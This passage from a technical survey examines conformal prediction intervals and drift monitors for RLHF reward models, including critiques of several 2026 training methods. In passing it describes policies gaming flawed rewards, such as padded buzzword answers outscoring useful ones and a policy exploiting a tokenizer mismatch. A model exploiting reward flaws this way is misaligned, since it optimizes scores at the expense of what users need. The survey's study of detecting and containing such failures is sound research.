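The paper also replaces the mixture approximation of the weights with a table of the probability that each past or candidate policy gives to each example. It rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, then uses the candidate's row as the weights. This is fast, but it treats the policies as fixed, so the weights do not account for how the labels influenced the choice of policy. In the example with responses A, B and C, it would give each response a weight of one third, although the correct weight for C is 47%. The margin therefore has to allow for that influence.

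The experiments included two small decision problems with real feedback, cancer diagnosis and stock selection. In both, the high-probability method had lower risk than the alternatives and met the target about as often as intended. Two tests with language models had no feedback. One used a fixed sequence of fine-tuned models to answer safety questions, and the other repeated the medical question-answering task, which involves no change of policy. On the medical task, the earlier method controlled the average risk but met the target in too few of the 1,000 splits. The high-probability method met it in enough of them and was less cautious than *Learn then Test*, an established method that requires independent data.

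### Limiting average loss and covering each rating

A limit on a policy's average loss provides a different guarantee from a reward interval. If the loss is 1 whenever raters give a response less than 3 out of 5, policy control can keep such responses to about 10% of the total, but it doesn't identify them. At β = 2 in the example above, 9.8% of all answers are misleading, but 40% of the flattering ones are. A 90% interval gives a range for each response, although its guarantee also holds only on average. It doesn't limit how bad the responses are, so a policy that writes only terrible answers can still have valid intervals.

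The developer can connect the two by counting a rating that falls outside its interval as the loss. Policy control then preserves coverage by restricting the policy instead of widening the intervals. In the earlier best-of-16 example, selection cut coverage from 95% to 59%. With a tolerance of 10% and unlimited calibration data, the cap would let the policy take only 20% of its responses from the top tenth, and the original intervals would have 90% coverage. But responses would average the 75th percentile of the reference policy's scores, compared with the 94th for best-of-16, so the developer would give up much of the gain from optimization.

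## Adaptive conformal methods and recalibration during training

Policy control and the weighted methods need the probability that each policy gives to a response. A developer who keeps receiving labels can do without them by widening the intervals when too many recent ratings fall outside and narrowing them when too few do. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proved that a simple rule of this kind brings the long-run error rate to the target for any sequence of data. The proof doesn't assume exchangeability, covariate shift or even randomness, but the rule needs labels, which arrive only at certain points in RLHF.

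### The update rule and its bound

The method replaces the fixed error rate α with a working level α_t, which changes after every labeled case:

1. Build the interval for case t as usual, but with error rate α_t. If α_t is below 0, return the whole scale. If it is above 1, return the empty set.
2. When the label arrives, set err_t to 1 if the interval missed it and to 0 otherwise.
3. Set α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t), where γ is a step size that the developer chooses.

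With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each label that falls outside its interval lowers the working level by 0.009, and each covered label raises it by 0.001. The level therefore stays constant on average when one label in ten falls outside its interval.

The bound on the error rate follows from the limited range of α_t:

1. The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each step changes it by less than γ. Below 0, the interval is the whole scale and can't miss, so the next step goes up. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the next step goes down.
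2. Adding up the first T updates gives α_(T+1) = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses).
3. Since α_(T+1) lies in that range, the number of misses can't be far from Tα. Rearranging gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With 1,000 labels and α = α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.91/10 = 0.091 at γ = 0.01 and 0.95/50 = 0.019 at γ = 0.05.

The same argument gives a much tighter bound on excess misses. The working level starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.1 + γ, so the share of misses can exceed the target by at most (0.1 + γ)/(Tγ). The looser bound applies only when the share of misses is below the target.

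| Step size γ | Two-sided bound after 1,000 labels | Guaranteed share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.181 | 0% to 12.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.9% to 11.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 8.1% to 10.3% |

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments on stock volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. Coverage within a moving window stayed about as close to 90% as it would if misses were independent, while coverage from fixed intervals sometimes fell well below that. Coverage still depended on the nonconformity score, and it swung much further from the target when they stopped dividing the stock errors by the predicted volatility.

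### What the bound allows

The bound applies to the average error rate over time, so it allows long stretches of bad intervals. Suppose a reward model is almost exactly right on 900 responses in a row. At γ = 0.01, the working level climbs from 0.1 to 1.0 and the intervals shrink to almost nothing. If the policy then moves to responses that the reward model misjudges, the next 100 intervals could all miss, and the error rate over all 1,000 responses would still be exactly 10%.

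Like marginal coverage, the bound allows a useless mix of empty sets and sets that span the whole scale, and adaptive inference can drift toward this behavior. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the working level from 0.1 to −0.035, and at least the next seven responses get the whole scale. Angelopoulos and colleagues analyze *quantile tracking*, a closely related method that adjusts the interval's half-width directly. With a fixed step size, its chance of covering the next label keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1, even when the data are independent draws from a single distribution.

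Smaller steps reduce these swings but slow the response to a shift. Suppose that, after optimization, the interval that used to cover 98% of ratings covers only 90%. In a simplified, noise-free model that Gibbs and Candès analyze, the miss rate of the old 90% interval jumps from 10% to 17%. The excess over 10% then halves every 75 labels at a step size of γ = 0.01 and every 15 labels at γ = 0.05.

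Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes the step size as labels arrive. It guarantees that, in every time window of a chosen length, the working levels have a pinball loss nearly as low as that of the best fixed level for that window. However, a low pinball loss doesn't guarantee a particular coverage rate in the window.

Another option is to shrink the steps over time. For quantile tracking with errors between 0 and B and step sizes η₁ ≥ η₂ ≥ …, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the share of misses after T labels is within (B + η₁)/(η_T·T) of the target. Errors on a 1–5 rating scale are at most 4 points. After 1,000 labels, a fixed step of 0.1 points gives a bound of 0.041, and steps that start at 4 points and shrink in proportion to t^(−0.6) give 0.126. The bound is looser with shrinking steps, but coverage at each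 time step converges to the target if the data are independent draws from one distribution and the model converges. A policy in training keeps changing, and the steps would be smallest late in the run, when the policy has probably moved furthest from where it started.

### When labels arrive in RLHF

Training against a frozen reward model produces reward scores but no human labels. The scores alone can't reveal the reward model's errors, so an adaptive method has no basis for adjusting its working level. Labels become available when people rate some responses during training or when the developer collects preferences between rounds.

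Ratings collected during training arrive late. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that if every label arrives at most d cases late, quantile tracking keeps the share of misses within

B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T

of the target. With 1,000 responses and a step of 0.1 points, the bound is 0.041 without delay, 0.05 with a delay of nine responses and 0.241 with a delay of 200.

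*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes a version that splits the data into interleaved sequences. With a delay of nine responses, there would be ten sequences, each updated without delay on every tenth response. This makes the proof simple, but each sequence gets only 100 of the 1,000 labels, so the ordinary bound for quantile tracking would be 0.41 instead of 0.05. In the paper's simulations, when errors were correlated over time, a delay did harm mainly in proportion to how quickly that correlation faded.

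Batches can also make the controller unstable. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that it can overshoot when it issues many predictions before the effect of an update can be measured. Suppose 500 ratings arrive together, 20% of them outside their intervals. At γ = 0.05, adding up the 500 updates lowers the working level by 2.5, so every interval covers the whole rating scale until the next batch. Averaging the errors over the batch, as that paper does, lowers the level by only 0.005. But each batch then counts as a single update, so after 20 batches the bound is 0.95, which is too loose to guarantee any coverage.

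A developer with 500 new ratings of the current policy's responses is better off rerunning split conformal prediction. Coverage for that policy then averages at least 90% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The developer can't also use these ratings to refit the reward model, and the guarantee ends when the policy changes.

Some labels never arrive because raters have time for only a fraction of the responses. If they rate a random tenth, the developer can keep the average update the same by giving each observed error ten times the weight. Wang and Simeone extend this idea to a system that can keep only a limited number of cases waiting for labels. The selection has to be random or otherwise unrelated to the errors. If users rate only the responses that annoyed them, the rule will adjust only to those responses.

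### Recalibrating on the current policy

Where a program can check answers, labels cost only computing time, so a developer can recalibrate repeatedly during training. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, do this to save computation. The underlying algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy answer each training problem a fixed number of times, here 32. A checker marks the answers, and the update favors those that score above the group's average. C-GRPO stops sampling early on problems where the policy's answer seems settled:

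1. Hold out 200 problems with known answers as a calibration set.
2. Every 50 training steps, have the current policy answer each of them 32 times. The nonconformity score is roughly the share of the policy's answers that were more common than the correct one.
3. Compute a conformal cutoff for each possible group size: 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers.
4. On each training problem, start with two answers and move up through these sizes. Stop when the prediction set contains exactly one answer.

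(Programs rarely repeat word for word, so for coding problems the score depends on how many attempts it takes to pass the tests.)

At each checkpoint and for each fixed group size, the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee still holds when the policy changes because the same policy answers both the calibration problems and the new ones, so only the problems need to be exchangeable.

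The procedure in the experiments has a weaker guarantee than this. It checks up to five sets per problem and stops at the first with a single answer, so it has several chances to stop at a wrong one. Calibrating each size at δ/5 would limit wrong stops to δ, but the experiments used δ for every size, so the limit is 5δ, or 60% at δ = 0.12. δ was also chosen using the same 200 problems that set the cutoffs. A wrong stop does little harm here, since no user sees the answer.

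Reusing the calibration problems creates another gap in the guarantee. The cutoffs from step 50 affect how the policy trains until step 100, so the policy at step 100 depends on the calibration set, which is another case of feedback covariate shift. Fayyazi and colleagues propose a correction for using several checkpoints, but it assumes that coverage is valid at each one. The calibration set influences the policy through only a few cutoffs, so the effect is probably small, and using new calibration problems at each checkpoint would remove it.

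Measured coverage was within 0.9 percentage points of the target on all six benchmarks. C-GRPO reached about the same accuracy as GRPO with 32 answers per problem, using 49% to 70% fewer training samples. Six calibrations used 38,400 answers. Calibration took 6.6% of the training time in large batches, but 36% to 47% with the released code's default settings.

Fayyazi and colleagues also tested a policy trained and calibrated on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, on other kinds of problems. The target was 88%:

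| Test problems | Measured coverage | Estimated total variation distance | Claimed lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 0 | 87.5% |
| MATH-Algebra | 83.6% | 0.06 | 81.5% |
| MATH-500 | 76.8% | 0.15 | 72.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.4% | 0.29 | 58.5% |

Recalibration kept up with the policy but not with the change of domain, because the calibration problems still came from GSM8K. On graduate-level science the error rate was two and a half times the target. The last column is not a real guarantee. The total variation bound requires the distance between the two distributions of problems, whereas these estimates use only a few features, such as solve rate and word overlap. Almost anyone can tell a grade-school word problem from a graduate physics question, so the true distance must be close to 1 and the bound close to zero. (The paper also gives 83.8% coverage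 against an 84% target for what seems to be the same policy on GSM8K, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

The same schedule could work for a reward model that predicts human ratings. A rating interval needs only one rated response per calibration prompt, so 200 prompts at six checkpoints would take 1,200 ratings. Training would have to wait for raters at each checkpoint. Between checkpoints, coverage could still fall by as much as the total variation distance between the current policy and the policy at the last checkpoint.

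### Calibrating the size of policy updates

In *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite adaptive conformal inference but calibrate the limits for *clipping*, which stops a training step from pushing a response's probability further once it has changed by more than a set factor. Their method, CSPO, measures this change by the geometric mean of the ratios of new to old token probabilities. It sets the clipping limits at quantiles of this mean from the two preceding training steps, so that about 10% of responses should fall outside them.

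Training produces these ratios automatically, so CSPO needs no human labels to set its limits. It also has no update after a miss, so the Gibbs–Candès bound doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues instead bound the share outside the limits by α + 2ε + 2D, where ε is the sampling error in the stored ratios and D measures how far their distribution has drifted. If α were 0.1 and ε and D were both 0.05, the bound would be 30% rather than 10%. Neither ε nor D is known in practice.

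Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained with CSPO completed 64% of tasks in a text-based household simulation, against 53% for the best alternative. They averaged 34.1% on mathematics benchmarks, against 33.4%. Even if these gains hold up, they are not evidence of how accurate a reward score is, because CSPO controls how often updates hit the clipping limits.

### Detecting that a guarantee has lapsed

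Recalibrating on a schedule uses up labels even when nothing has changed. The developer could instead rate a small random sample of new responses and recalibrate once the errors look different. Running an ordinary significance test after every rating would eventually produce a false alarm, and *conformal martingales* avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets:

1. For each newly rated response, compute a p-value: the share of errors, among the calibration errors and the new one, that are at least as large as the new error (with ties broken at random). Then add the case to the calibration set.
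2. Start with a wealth of 1. Before each rating, choose a nonnegative function f whose average between 0 and 1 is 1. After the rating, multiply the wealth by f(p-value).
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches c.

As long as the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the bettor's capital ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

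One possible bet triples the wealth when the p-value is at most 0.1, which is roughly when a 90% interval misses, and multiplies it by 0.78 otherwise. In the earlier example with normal errors, best-of-16 raised the miss rate from 10% to 31%. The wealth would then grow by about 18% per rating and reach 100 after roughly 28 ratings, or about 2,800 responses if people rated 1% of them. But if the miss rate rose only to 15%, the wealth would tend to shrink and the alarm might never sound. A more cautious bet, with factors of 1.5 and 0.94, would detect that shift after about 380 ratings.

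An ordinary martingale also reacts to harmless changes. When Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested one on medical spending data in *WATCH*, it raised an alarm even though the shift had increased coverage. WATCH avoids such alarms by computing the p-values with estimated likelihood ratios. An alarm then means that reweighting can't account for the new errors, either because the ratios are wrong or because labels for the same input have changed.

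WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, which needs no labels. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the method attributes the problem to a change in the labels. If both do, it attributes the problem to a covariate shift too large for reweighting to correct. This diagnosis would be unreliable in RLHF because optimization itself changes the responses. The method would attribute the alarms to covariate shift even if raters had changed their standards at the same time.

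On three tabular datasets in which the labels for a given input changed, the martingales detected the change after an average of 115 to 192 cases. A test that tracks the miss rate directly took 475 to 813 cases, with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

That 1% limit holds only under certain conditions. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem after finding a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected version lets the data distribution depend on which examples came earlier, but not on their order. A policy trained on successive batches of the monitored ratings could violate this condition. Their implementation also freezes the calibration set once reweighting begins. As Angelopoulos and colleagues note, p-values computed against one fixed set are dependent, so the limit is then only approximate.

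Late ratings don't invalidate the limit if the delay is independent of the outcome and the developer fixes each bet before the batch arrives, as *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves for a related monitoring method. Human ratings may not meet the first condition, because raters probably take longer over difficult responses. Reward models may also make larger errors on those responses, in which case the earliest ratings would make the reward model look more accurate than it is.

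## Conformal reward intervals used in policy training

The monitors described above check whether an interval still deserves trust, but the interval itself doesn't affect the policy. Several methods from 2026 go further and use conformal intervals or sets to decide how strongly, and in which direction, each update pushes the policy. (C-GRPO isn't one of them, since Fayyazi and colleagues use conformal cutoffs only to set the number of answers per problem.)

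Using conformal reward intervals in policy training causes two problems for the coverage guarantee. First, the calibration labels influence the policy, which creates feedback covariate shift. Second, each policy update depends on how several responses compare, but the guarantee applies to one response at a time. For eight responses with 90% intervals, it ensures only that all eight intervals are right at once at least 20% of the time. Even if the misses were independent, the figure would be about 43%.

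### Shrinking the update for uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes how GRPO computes a response's *advantage*, which determines how strongly an update raises or lowers the response's probability. Ordinary GRPO uses (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where rᵢ is the response's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, a padded answer full of buzzwords scores 20, and the group mean is 9. The padded answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one gets −0.15, so training makes the useful answer less likely.

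Their method, UARM, reduces the advantage of a response with a wide interval:

1. Train the reward model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating. The median serves as the reward.
2. The quantiles divide the rating scale into slots that should each contain the rating equally often. For each calibration response, find the smallest number m such that the narrowest run of m adjacent slots contains the rating.
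3. Let M be the usual conformal quantile of these numbers. The interval for a new response is its narrowest run of M slots.
4. Convert the width into a noise variance, nᵢ = (widthᵢ/1.645)² for 90% intervals. Subtract the group's average noise variance from σ² to get the signal variance s², which has a floor just above zero.
5. Use the advantage [s²/(s² + nᵢ)] × (rᵢ − μ)/s.

Pan and colleagues state that the intervals have 90% coverage under exchangeability alone. But their proof also requires the narrowest run of each length to contain the shorter ones, which can fail when raters split into two camps. Suppose there are four slots with widths 1, 5, 2 and 2, and each contains 25% of the ratings. The narrowest run of two is the last two slots, and the narrowest run of three is the first three. Ratings in the second slot have m = 3 and all others have a smaller m, so M will be 3. The interval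 then leaves out the last slot and covers only 75% of ratings. Returning every slot in the narrowest runs of all lengths up to M would restore the guarantee.

Marginal coverage isn't enough for an interval's width to show how reliable an individual score is. Pan and colleagues prove conditional coverage only in the limit of infinite data, and only when the draws are independent, the rating distribution has a single peak, and the learned quantiles converge to the true ones.

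The conversion in step 4 also exaggerates the noise. If ratings are normally distributed, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation. Rater disagreement widens the interval too. In the earlier example of a perfect model and a single rater, the interval was 2.6 points wide, which gives nᵢ = 2.5. If the predicted ratings in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting the noise leaves no signal and s² drops to its floor. With the floor of 10⁻⁶ that Lee and colleagues used when they reimplemented UARM, a response half a point above the mean gets an advantage of 0.0002 instead of 1.

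The main experiments test the reward model on held-out data. For each uncertainty method, Pan and colleagues selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in their labels the predictions explained (R²):

| Dataset | Label | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best alternative | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
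| UltraFeedback | Overall score | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM also had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF the error was 0.013, against 0.042 for the best alternative.

This comparison includes neither coverage nor interval width. It also doesn't separate how accurate the predictions are from how well a method picks out the accurate ones. Ordinary split conformal prediction gives every response an interval of the same width, so it can't tell which predictions are more accurate, yet its R² was higher than the random half's on all three datasets (0.378 against 0.357 on HelpSteer, for example). Some of UARM's lead may therefore come from better predictions.

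Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of online RLHF to future work and warn that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable. They calibrate once, on part of the preference dataset, and don't correct for later changes in the policy. Even marginal coverage therefore applies only to responses like those in the dataset.

### Suspicious rewards and the group average

In the brief-tip example, UARM would shrink the padded answer's advantage almost to zero, but the useful answer's advantage would stay negative. The padded answer still raises the group mean to 9, and multiplying an advantage by a positive weight can't change its sign.

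*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of a suspicious reward before computing the group average. It scores each response in two ways and uses trusted responses to calibrate a conformal cutoff for the gap between the two scores. A reward keeps its full weight if the gap is below the cutoff, and its weight falls exponentially as the gap grows beyond it.

At α = 0.05, at most 5% of clean responses lose weight, provided they are exchangeable with the trusted ones. This limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the method catches any inflated rewards. For example, an error that raises both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. During training, the 5% limit rises by the total variation distance between the current policy's clean responses and the trusted ones. Tian and colleagues point out that training on the policy's own responses doesn't guarantee either exchangeability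 or a bound on this distance.

The first STAR-GRPO experiment used two reward scores. One came from passing the policy's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, and a policy can exploit this mismatch. The other came from decoding the response into text first. Training with STAR-GRPO on the text-based score raised it by 1.8 points in 855 steps. A control run with ordinary GRPO, which has no conformal weights, raised the same score by 3.2 points with responses about a fifth as long. The two runs also averaged the loss differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. But the average weight never fell below 0.98, so the weights probably had little effect.

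The second experiment, on medical questions, used a fixed cutoff, and Tian and colleagues claim no coverage for it. Scores from an independent language-model judge were still higher than with ordinary GRPO (0.317 against 0.271).

### Comparing reward intervals in pairs

Range-GRPO, by Lee and colleagues, avoids the group average by comparing responses two at a time. If response i has an interval with midpoint cᵢ and half-width hᵢ, and the group has G responses, its advantage is

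(1/G) × the sum over all other responses j of [λ/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ)] × (cᵢ − cⱼ).

The interval midpoints determine which response wins each comparison. A wide interval for either response reduces the comparison's weight by an amount controlled by the setting λ. If all intervals have zero width, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and λ = 1:

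| Response | Interval | Midpoint | True reward | Advantage from midpoints | Advantage from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.54 | +0.113 | +0.082 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

The advantage of response 2 changes sign:

1. The comparison with response 1 has a weight of 1/(0.03 + 0.35 + 1) = 0.725 and contributes 0.725 × (0.53 − 0.65) = −0.087.
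2. The comparison with response 3 has a weight of 1/(0.03 + 0.03 + 1) = 0.943 and contributes 0.943 × (0.53 − 0.43) = +0.094.
3. The sum is +0.007. Dividing by 3 gives +0.002.

Training now makes response 2 slightly more likely, which is correct because its true reward is above the average of 0.50. Training still favors response 1 much more strongly, although it is worse than response 2.

Coverage doesn't justify the change of sign, because true rewards of 0.90, 0.53 and 0.43 would also lie inside the three intervals and would put response 2 below average. The sign also depends on λ, and the advantage is negative again for any λ above 1.54.

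In one example from the training logs, seven of eight answers were correct. The pairwise rule changed the advantage of one correct answer from about −0.002 to +0.003. The other six correct answers had advantages of around 0.1 under either rule, so the change of sign made little practical difference.

### Coverage and accuracy under Range-GRPO

Lee and colleagues re-estimate RoWCI's calibration weights at every unlabeled update, using fresh responses from the current policy. The calibration responses and their errors stay fixed. The new weights do not correct for changes within a judgment state or for the intervals' influence on the policy.

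They measured coverage only in the word-choice task mentioned earlier, in which GPT-2-small picks one of ten words and a hidden rule ranks the words. The top word earns a reward of 1.0 and the last one 0.1. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the policy picks the top word. The table compares three ways of turning intervals into advantages, with a coverage target of 90%:

| Advantage rule | Coverage | Average width | Accuracy |
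|---|---|---|---|
| UARM weights | 94.4% | 0.43 | 20.4% |
| Midpoint minus group mean | 93.0% | 0.37 | 31.8% |
| Range-GRPO | 93.1% | 0.36 | 39.4% |

The best coverage coincided with the worst accuracy, so coverage can't explain the differences in training results. The accuracy figures are also very noisy, with standard deviations across three runs of 7.7 points for Range-GRPO and 14.1 for the midpoint rule, so the 7.6-point lead is less than one standard error. The coverage figures are averages over the whole training run, which could hide a decline toward the end.

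The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics prompts with known answers and 1,024 unlabeled prompts from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The reference reward is whether the answer is correct, not whether people prefer it. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6% on other subjects. TraPO, the best alternative that did not use labels for the MMLU-Pro prompts, averaged 40.6% and 52.9%, and UARM averaged 39.1% and 50.0%. Training with known answers for all 2,048 prompts gave 41.9% and 57.8%. Lee and colleagues ran each of their own configurations only once.

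Neither the main results nor the appendices give coverage for these experiments, and there are good reasons to doubt that it stayed at 90%. The calibration set was eight responses to each of 96 mathematics prompts, and training reused it for about 75 updates. The judgment state records, for example, whether a judge model could verify the answer and how many other responses agreed with it. The intervals are valid only if these features predict correctness as well in law or history as they do in mathematics. Training could also make the policy's responses agree more often on wrong answers, which would change the accuracy within a state.

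The interval widths in these experiments add little information about reliability. The label is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the method divides the error of the predicted reward v by twice the distance from v to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This scaled error is exactly 0.5 whenever v is on the same side of 0.5 as the label, except for predictions very close to 0 or 1. If that holds for more than 90% of the calibration weight, the cutoff will normally be 0.5, and a prediction of 0.85 gets the interval from 0.70 to 1. The width then depends only on v, so Range-GRPO in effect gives more weight to comparisons between extreme predictions, whether or not those predictions are reliable.

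### Training against the worst-case reward gap

LatentCP-DPO trains a policy with the sets of reward gaps described earlier. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response. Let z be the policy's margin, meaning the difference between these rewards for responses A and B. Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fit a first policy with ordinary DPO on labeled comparisons. Use other labeled comparisons to calibrate the preference sets, and convert these into sets of gaps.
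2. Collect new pairs of responses without labels. For each pair, find the gap in the set under which the policy's predictions would have the lowest expected log-likelihood.
3. Choose the policy that maximizes the average of these worst cases.

Take α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05 again, and a pair whose preference set contains only "A preferred". For a positive margin, the worst gap in the set gives A a probability of exactly 0.75, and the objective is

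0.75 · log σ(z) + 0.25 · log σ(−z).

This is highest when σ(z) = 0.75, or z = 1.10. Ordinary DPO on a pair labeled "A preferred" would always favor a larger margin. If the preference set contains both outcomes, the best margin is zero.

Here the coverage guarantee survives training because the pairs come from a fixed collection rather than from the policy being trained, so optimization can't change them. But the guarantee covers only gaps between responses like those in the collection, and the final policy may write quite different responses. Liu and colleagues also bound how much regularized reward the policy loses compared with the best policy, assuming the preference model is correct. The bound weakens as the collection becomes less representative of the responses that matter. They leave an online version to future work.

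The caution has a lasting cost. If the true gap for the pair above is 3, the target margin is still 1.10, and more unlabeled pairs only bring the policy closer to that target. Liu and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss includes a term proportional to

(1 − 2γ/α)² × (γ + 1/m),

where m is the number of calibration comparisons. The number of unlabeled pairs doesn't appear in it. In one simulation, the loss fell from 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ with 128 unlabeled pairs to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ with about a million, and by then it had practically reached its floor.

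The main language-model test used rankings of six responses, which have 720 possible orders. Across 50 coverage levels, prediction sets from Qwen3-8B policies trained with LatentCP-DPO were on average 2.78% smaller than those from ordinary DPO. At a coverage target of about 81%, they contained 315 orders instead of 325. Pairwise accuracy was nearly the same, at 66.6% against 66.5%.

After training, each policy got a new cutoff computed from 1,500 freshly labeled rankings, so the coverage of these sets comes from recalibration. The smaller sets mean that the policy's implied rewards predict rankings slightly more sharply, but they aren't evidence that a guarantee from before training carried over. For more than 70% of prompts, the sets used during training didn't determine the order of even one pair of responses.

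On human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset, recalibrated 90% prediction sets covered 89.0% of choices with LatentCP-DPO and 88.3% with ordinary DPO. With 500 calibration pairs and 1,200 test pairs, both rates are within about one standard deviation of the target. About two thirds of the sets contained both outcomes.

The clearest training benefit appeared with noisy labels. When Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels, ordinary DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth epochs, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. This benefit may come from *label smoothing*, a standard technique that treats each label as wrong with a fixed probability, rather than from the conformal sets. When the margin is positive and the set contains only "A preferred", LatentCP-DPO's objective is the same as label smoothing with probability γ/α. In this test, that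 probability was 0.1/0.5 = 20%, exactly the share of flipped labels. The test compared LatentCP-DPO only with ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show whether the conformal sets add anything beyond ordinary label smoothing at 20%.

### Weighting comparisons by the reliability of the answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, apply conformal prediction to the answers instead of the rewards or preferences. They argue that the policy learns little from a comparison between two unreliable answers. An answer counts as reliable if the language model gives it a high probability, or if it's similar to what the model usually writes for that prompt. They use 100 calibration examples per dataset to set cutoffs for two prediction sets, with 50% and 80% coverage. They then multiply each comparison's loss, in DPO or in fitting a reward model, by a weight that depends on which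 of the two sets contain its answers.

The conformal guarantee doesn't support this use. It concerns the probability that a set contains a correct answer, and a set with one correct answer and nine wrong ones satisfies it. An answer in an 80% set therefore need not be correct 80% of the time. The weighting rule is also ambiguous, because every answer in the 50% set is also in the 80% set. Chen and colleagues describe the set with higher coverage as more reliable, but the answers found only in that set are the less typical ones.

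Chen and colleagues tested three language models on three datasets, with both DPO and a reward model. In all 18 combinations, the average score was 0.3 to 1.6 points higher (out of 100) than with ordinary training. GPT-4o gave the scores, and the preference labels also came from AI feedback, so the tests don't measure agreement with human raters. The researchers also didn't measure whether the answer sets reached their target coverage.

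The researchers report that the weights had less effect when they lowered the higher coverage level from 80% to 60%, close to the other level. Training still beat ordinary DPO, so something other than the weights may account for part of the gain. In the ranking test by Liu and colleagues, an adapted version of the method matched ordinary DPO at 66.5% pairwise accuracy.

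## Whether the assumptions can hold in RLHF

Suppose people have rated the reference policy's responses, and a developer wants 90% intervals for ratings of the optimized policy's responses. The weighted method provides useful ones if five premises hold:

1. Raters judge any given response as they did during calibration.
2. The reference policy could have written every response that the optimized policy writes.
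3. The developer knows the likelihood ratio between the two.
4. The weighted calibration set still contains enough information.
5. Nobody used the calibration labels to choose the policy.

The coverage proof requires every premise except the fourth. If only the fourth fails, the guarantee still holds, but many intervals span the whole rating scale.

### Premise 1: stable raters

The first premise is the covariate-shift assumption applied to the full text of the prompt and response. It requires raters to be consistent, but not to be right about quality. Optimizing a policy doesn't change the raters, so the premise is plausible if the same people rate under the same instructions. In simulations it can hold by construction. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) replaces the human raters with a fixed reward model of seven billion parameters.

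Human raters are less predictable. Developers revise guidelines and hire new raters, and either change can alter the rating of the same text. Raters may also grade a response relative to others they have seen recently, in which case the rating depends on more than the prompt and response. For example, a padded answer might lose its appeal once every answer is padded.

Re-rating old calibration responses takes little work and can show whether rating standards have changed. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average change over 100 re-rated responses has a standard error of about 0.11, so a general shift of half a point would be obvious. But the old responses contain few examples of behaviors that the optimized policy has picked up. If new guidelines penalize a kind of flattery that the reference policy rarely wrote, re-rating them will probably not reveal the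 change.

The premise is also much weaker if the developer computes weights from a summary of the text, as the fabricated citations showed.

### Premise 2: responses that were possible but very unlikely

A language model's last layer gives every token a positive probability, so every response is possible in principle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* and also bound the probability ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a response's probability under the optimum of the KL-penalized objective differs from its probability under the reference model by a factor of at most exp(R/β), which is about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

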